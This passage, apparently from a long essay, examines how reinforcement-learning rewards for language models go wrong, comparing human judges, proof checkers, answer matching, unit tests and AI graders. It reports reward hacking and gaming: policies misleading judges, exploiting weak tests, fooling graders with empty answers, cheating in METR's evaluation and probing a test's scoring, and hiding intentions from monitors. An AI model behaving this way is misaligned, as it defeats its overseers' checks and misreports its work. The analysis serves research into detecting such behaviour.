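Giving judges more time usually belongs in the second group. A judge with an hour will catch mistakes that a judge with three minutes misses, but training against the judge with an hour will favour mistakes that survive an hour's reading. The same is true of tools that the judge has to decide how to use, such as the students' home-made tests. Full access to an agent's logs does more, provided someone can read them all, because it removes the opportunity to hide a failure.

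The answer key for the long passages suggests a better method. It came from three to five people who answered the questions with no time limit and, equally important, without reading the trained model's arguments, so those arguments couldn't sway them. A developer can likewise have people answer a question before they see the policy's response, then compare the two answers. This restores the judges' independence when answers are short enough to compare, but it doesn't work for an essay, or for a proof that nobody else can produce.

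Judges who aren't users can resist some kinds of influence. They have less reason to enjoy flattery aimed at someone else, and if they have never talked to the chatbot, it can't have changed their minds. But they can still miss a subtle error or a hidden failure. They also stop being a separate check once their verdicts enter the training data, because the policy can then learn to exploit their weaknesses too.

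Keeping some judges out of training doesn't always stop the model from misleading them. The trained model in Wen and colleagues' study misled readers who had supplied none of the judgements used in training, presumably because those readers had much the same weaknesses as the training signal. A developer who suspects that the judges used in training reward confidence, for example, needs outside judges who don't.

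A delayed outcome restores the judge's independence when it records a fact that the policy can't alter. A traveller who reaches the airport without a ticket will know that the chatbot lied. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which suggests that waiting would have helped there too. But asking users later whether they are satisfied isn't the same as checking an outcome. Bob would be satisfied a year after his conversion, so a long delay can reward the influence it was meant to detect.

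AI-assisted critique and debate give the judge an opponent's account of the response. A critic may point to an input that crashes the program, or a quotation that doesn't appear in the passage, which the judge can check directly, however eloquent the policy is. If the critic offers only another argument, the judge still has to decide which text sounds better. The two AI systems are then competing to persuade the judge, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that the number of claims could influence the judge more than their accuracy. Limiting the length of both sides' arguments would reduce the advantage of making more claims, but not remove it.

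A critic may also share the policy's blind spots. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have seldom tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors. Williams and colleagues used language models to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation.

### Overoptimisation that doesn't involve the judge

New labels remain useful because much overoptimisation does not come from influencing judges. Gao and colleagues observed overoptimisation with a frozen gold model, which no response could change, and Wolf and colleagues found that repeated labelling by a fixed judge prevented the worst of the damage.

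Older examples of reward hacking are often obvious to people. Wen and colleagues list a boat in a computer game that kept circling to hit the same target, and a summariser whose high-scoring summaries were barely readable. Another model, trained on a reward model fitted to votes on a question-and-answer site, produced long answers of lower quality. In cases like these, people rate the high-scoring output poorly. The fitting gap is large, and the chemists' loop can close it.

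Wang and colleagues consider exploiting surface features, such as length, the most common form of reward hacking. New labels will correct it where judges don't share the reward model's bias toward those features.

A developer can tell which gap is growing by including some questions with known answers in each round of labelling. If the judges' verdicts fall short of the learned scores, refitting should help. If the verdicts match the scores but the judges accept more wrong answers each round, further rounds of the same labelling will make the policy worse. In the programming experiment, the developer would have seen the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rise from 29.6% to 47.9%. The test can't cover questions whose answers nobody knows yet, where judges may be easiest to mislead.

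## Verifiable rewards and AI graders as fixed references

Developers can use questions with known answers to train the policy as well as to check the judges. A program computes the reward by running unit tests, comparing a final answer with the right one, or checking a proof. Developers call this a verifiable reward. Where no program can judge the responses, they can use an AI grader. Programs and AI graders don't get tired, and a developer can keep an exact copy of either, so both look more like DFT than a human judge does.

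A program that marks a response in seconds needs no reward model to approximate it, so the policy can train on the reference directly, just as a chemist would run every simulation with DFT if DFT were fast enough. The fitting gap, between the score used in training and the reference's score, is then zero. The chemists' loop has nothing to correct, and any failure comes from the gap between the reference's score and the quality the developer wanted.

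### Seven references compared

The table rates seven references on five properties. A reference is "accurate" if it judges ordinary responses correctly. It is "out of the policy's reach" if, on responses that training has selected for their high scores, the policy can't get a better verdict without doing better work. The ratings are rough, and a careful developer can improve several of them.

| Reference | Repeatable | Cheap to query | Accurate for the real aim | Covers the whole task | Out of the policy's reach |
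|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | Yes, with strict settings | Seconds to hours of computing | Usually, with known weak spots | Yes, for energies and forces | Yes |
| Proof checker | Yes | Yes, once the proof is in a formal language | Almost perfectly, if the formal statement is right | Correctness only | Nearly, if people fix the statement |
| Unit tests | Mostly | Yes | Varies widely | Only the behaviour they test | Only if well isolated |
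| Answer matching | Yes | Almost free | Yes, if the answer is unique and hard to guess | Final answer only | Yes, if the answers stay hidden |
| AI grader with a rubric | Partly | Yes | Depends on the rubric and the grader | Only the listed points | No |
| Plain AI grader | Partly | Yes | Uncertain | In principle | No |
| People | Partly | A minute to hours of work | Often the best available | In principle | No |

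No program scores well in every column. The programs that are hardest to influence cover only part of most tasks. People and plain AI graders can consider anything in a response, but they can be influenced.

Verifiable rewards also carry little information, because the program often returns only pass or fail. If the policy succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, each verdict carries about 0.011 bits on average, and if it never succeeds, the verdicts provide no training signal. Running many checks with little compute makes up for this only on problems the policy already solves occasionally.

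### What a proof checker certifies

Proof checkers are the closest equivalent to DFT. In the best known, Lean, mathematicians rewrite a proof as code and a computer checks every step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that this reduces the need for repeated checking by hand. The verdict depends on a small core program, the kernel, so eloquent writing doesn't help an invalid proof pass.

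The kernel itself can contain mistakes. In July 2026, release notes from Lean (2026) reported a bug that let the kernel accept false theorems. A forum user, skybrian, quotes the developers' account of its discovery in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A researcher had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the famous unsolved Collatz conjecture that relied on the bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a full report.

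Other programmers have written their own kernels in different languages. According to slides from Lean (2026), disagreements between kernels expose bugs that would go unnoticed with only one. This is the committee method again, but the members have much less in common. At least one of the independent kernels didn't have the July bug.

A sound kernel guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not be the intended one. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the Lean translation omits the condition that the two numbers are prime, the theorem becomes trivial, and the kernel will correctly accept a one-line proof.

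Training would reinforce translation errors that make a statement trivial to prove. Suppose a policy writes both the translation and the proof. It proves the intended statement once in 10,000 attempts, but one translation in 100 accidentally makes the statement trivial. About 99% of the proofs that pass will then be of the wrong statement.

People can prevent this by writing or checking the formal statement before training starts. Proof checking still depends on human judgement, but people need to check each statement only once, however many proofs the policy attempts. The policy doesn't write the statement, which may take ten lines when its proof takes thousands. In RLHF, people have to judge new responses for as long as the policy keeps changing.

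Hansen (2026) argues in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that no program could do this job completely, because resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no computer can do. This worst-case result doesn't prevent a mathematician from checking a particular statement.

### OpenAI's mathematics release

Hansen's main example is OpenAI's proof, announced in September 2026, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and checking it took another 17. Hansen found that the Lean proof doesn't match the one in the accompanying paper.

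The theorem may well have been proved. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean check would justify a reward for proving the theorem but not one for writing a correct paper, because the paper would contain a different proof from the one checked.

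On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. If each family has one main result, more than 200 were released without this check. OpenAI had formalised all ten results in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August.

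A day later, OpenAI revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because of a sign error in one proof that also affected two related papers. A human reader can easily miss a wrong sign that a proof checker would reject. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but is concerned about the proofs that have not been formalised.

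Even if every proof were formalised, Lean couldn't check whether a result is new or important, or whether anyone can follow the argument. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Training a policy only to satisfy Lean's kernel doesn't reward it for writing proofs that people can understand.

### Matching a final answer

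Most mathematics training uses a simpler check, in which a program compares the policy's final answer with a stored one. This check suits questions with a single short answer. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), a full research-level argument is hard to verify without expert review.

Because the program checks only the answer, it rewards correct guesses. Suppose the policy can't solve a four-option question and guesses at random 64 times. About 16 guesses will be correct, and training will reinforce the reasoning that came with them, even though it had nothing to do with the answer. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, there is only about a 6% chance that at least one of the 64 guesses will be correct. Wang and colleagues warn that rewarding the outcome alone encourages models to guess and to fabricate reasoning. A developer can choose questions on which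 guesses rarely succeed, but a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning still gets the same reward as one reached through sound reasoning.

Exact comparison also rejects correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "one half" instead of "0.5". Developers can solve this by having a language model compare the answers, but that introduces errors that exact comparison would avoid. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that such graders often gave credit to responses with no content, such as a lone colon or a phrase announcing that the solution would follow.

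### Tests that reject correct programs

Unit tests are a repeatable reference, but they can still be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code without seeing the tests. The change is accepted only if it passes every test for that problem. In 2024, three experts independently reviewed each problem to remove bad ones.

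OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

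The auditors looked only at problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. They found about 82 flawed problems, which is 16% of the 500. Choosing failures also made the audit good at finding tests that reject correct programs but poor at finding tests that accept wrong ones. A model will usually pass a test that is too easy, so the problem won't be in the sample.

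OpenAI became suspicious when another of its models, GPT-5.2, solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one case, the model recalled a parameter name from the software's release notes in its written reasoning. A policy trained on such tests would learn to remember or guess the names the original programmers chose.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents working with a researcher judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. A separate audit of the full set, described in the forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

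The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound one.

Chemists can correct a faulty dataset by recomputing it with stricter settings. But a stricter test suite isn't always closer to what the developer wants, since much of the trouble in SWE-bench came from tests that were too strict. To repair a test, someone has to decide what the program was supposed to do. Once engineers have repaired it, the test gives the corrected result every time.

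### Tests that accept incomplete ones

Some of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro have the opposite fault, with tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1%. The two faults partly offset each other when the benchmark is used to measure ability, but weak tests are worse for training because they reward incomplete fixes.

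The optimal policy under a KL penalty scales the starting probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor, so more training doesn't favour complete fixes over incomplete ones that pass the same tests. If the starting policy writes a complete fix in 10% of its attempts and an incomplete fix that passes in 30%, training can eliminate the attempts that fail, but three-quarters of the programs that pass will still be incomplete.

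A policy can also pass a test by cheating. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In June 2026, it tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same setup (METR, 2026). It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

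If METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, which is its usual practice, the horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. (OpenAI had to approve the published account, though METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.)

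All three calculations used the same tests and the same attempts by the model. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20 because of a decision about which attempts were legitimate, and that decision couldn't be made from the tests. A developer who uses the same tests as a training reward, with nothing to detect cheating, has in effect chosen to count cheating as success.

Adding a cheating detector to the reward makes the detector part of the reference, so the policy can learn to evade it. METR approves of OpenAI not training against the model's written reasoning, because such training would push the model to conceal its intentions. METR also says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to hide it.

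Keeping the tests and solutions away from the policy helps, whereas a DFT program needs no such protection from the atoms it models. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied existing solutions from the projects' histories. The isolation also has to withstand an active search. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents acted outside a test that summer, apparently to learn how it was scored.

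### A frozen AI grader

An AI grader with fixed parameters and fixed instructions is a fixed function from text to scores. Its scores may still vary between runs if it chooses its words at random, as Wang and Xiong's grader did. If each run had an 83% chance of giving the usual verdict, roughly the average for their grader, the majority of nine runs would give it 99% of the time. A developer can therefore easily make the grader repeatable, but when its usual verdict is wrong, the majority verdict will usually be wrong too.

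Some biases in AI graders are easy to cancel. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) showed that graders often changed their verdict when two answers swapped places. A developer can run both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie, which works because an answer's position has nothing to do with its quality.

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove a grader's preference for longer answers or for its own text, because neither depends on order. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports that graders scored their own text above other text that people considered equally good. If a developer uses one model as both the starting policy and the grader, the policy begins with the kind of text that the grader overrates.

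Training exploits any biases the grader still has. An overrated response gets the same high score every time, and when the grader's score is the reward, there is no separate fitted model to correct. The errors can also be very large. For example, a grader that gives full marks to a response containing only a colon is wrong by the entire scale. Human graders can also be misled, but few would approve a blank answer.

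Graders may also share mistakes with the policy. Wang and colleagues describe the target in this kind of training as one model's approximation of human values, compressed into a score, so the policy can learn to raise the grader's score instead of satisfying the people the grader represents. Raychev and colleagues saw a related failure with graders fitted to a frozen judge, where quality as measured by that judge peaked and then dropped.

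### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one broad question with many narrow ones, such as whether an answer addresses every part of the request. Narrow questions are easier to answer correctly and easier for a person to audit. Wang and Xiong automatically extracted their rules from only 256 pairs of responses, and merging duplicates left 1 to 2% of the original list. An 8-billion-parameter model then checked each response against the rules during training.

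After correcting for length, the resulting policy won 21.6% of comparisons against GPT-4, compared with 15.1% for the same training without the rules. But another AI grader judged those comparisons, so the policy may still have learned to produce what AI graders score highly. The rules also matched human preferences better than they matched language-model preferences, which is mildly reassuring.

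Wang and Xiong had the grader mark a rule as satisfied only if the response was also concise, presumably because a longer response can satisfy more rules. This fix is sensible, but a response can still cover everything a rubric lists and be wrong. A rubric for medical answers might require a dose, a warning about side effects and advice on when to see a doctor. An answer with the wrong dose could satisfy all three. If the developer adds a rule that the dose must be correct, the grader has to know the correct dose, and checking that rule is as hard as judging the answer as a whole.

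### Updating the grader

A developer who discovers that a policy is exploiting the grader will usually want to retrain the grader or change its instructions. This may fix the fault, but it also means the grader is no longer a fixed reference. If a policy averages 8 out of 10 with the grader used in March, and a later version of the policy averages 7 with the grader used in June, the policy may have got worse or the new grader may be stricter.

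Chemists who switch to another version of DFT have the same problem and solve it by recomputing their data. Developers can rescore old responses much more easily with an AI grader than with people. They can keep the March grader, run both versions on the same saved responses, and find out how much of the change came from the grader. If they depend on another company's model, they can do this only while the company still offers the old version.

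Rescoring makes the two versions of the grader comparable but doesn't show which is better. The developer usually decides which to trust by comparing samples of each version's verdicts with people's verdicts. People therefore remain the reference for the grader, and their weaknesses as judges still affect it.

### Which tasks have a fixed reference

Speeding up an existing program is about as close to the chemist's situation as any task in AI. The old program supplies the right output for any input, as DFT supplies an energy for any arrangement of atoms. A developer can run the new program on thousands of inputs that the policy has never seen, compare its outputs with the old program's and measure its running time, provided the new program can't call the old one or tamper with the clock. Proving a formally stated theorem is equally close if people have checked the statement. Numerical problems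 with a single, hard-to-guess answer are fairly close if only the answer matters.

Most software is harder to verify. Tests can show that a program handles certain cases, but not that it handles every case its users will meet or that another programmer could maintain it. No test can settle whether advice, an essay or an answer to a contested question is good, so people or AI graders that imitate them have to judge it.

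Many tasks are only partly checkable by a program. A program could check every figure in a company report against the accounts, but not whether the report discusses the right figures. Rewarding only the checkable part may harm the rest, because the policy can reduce its errors by including fewer figures. This happened with news summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.
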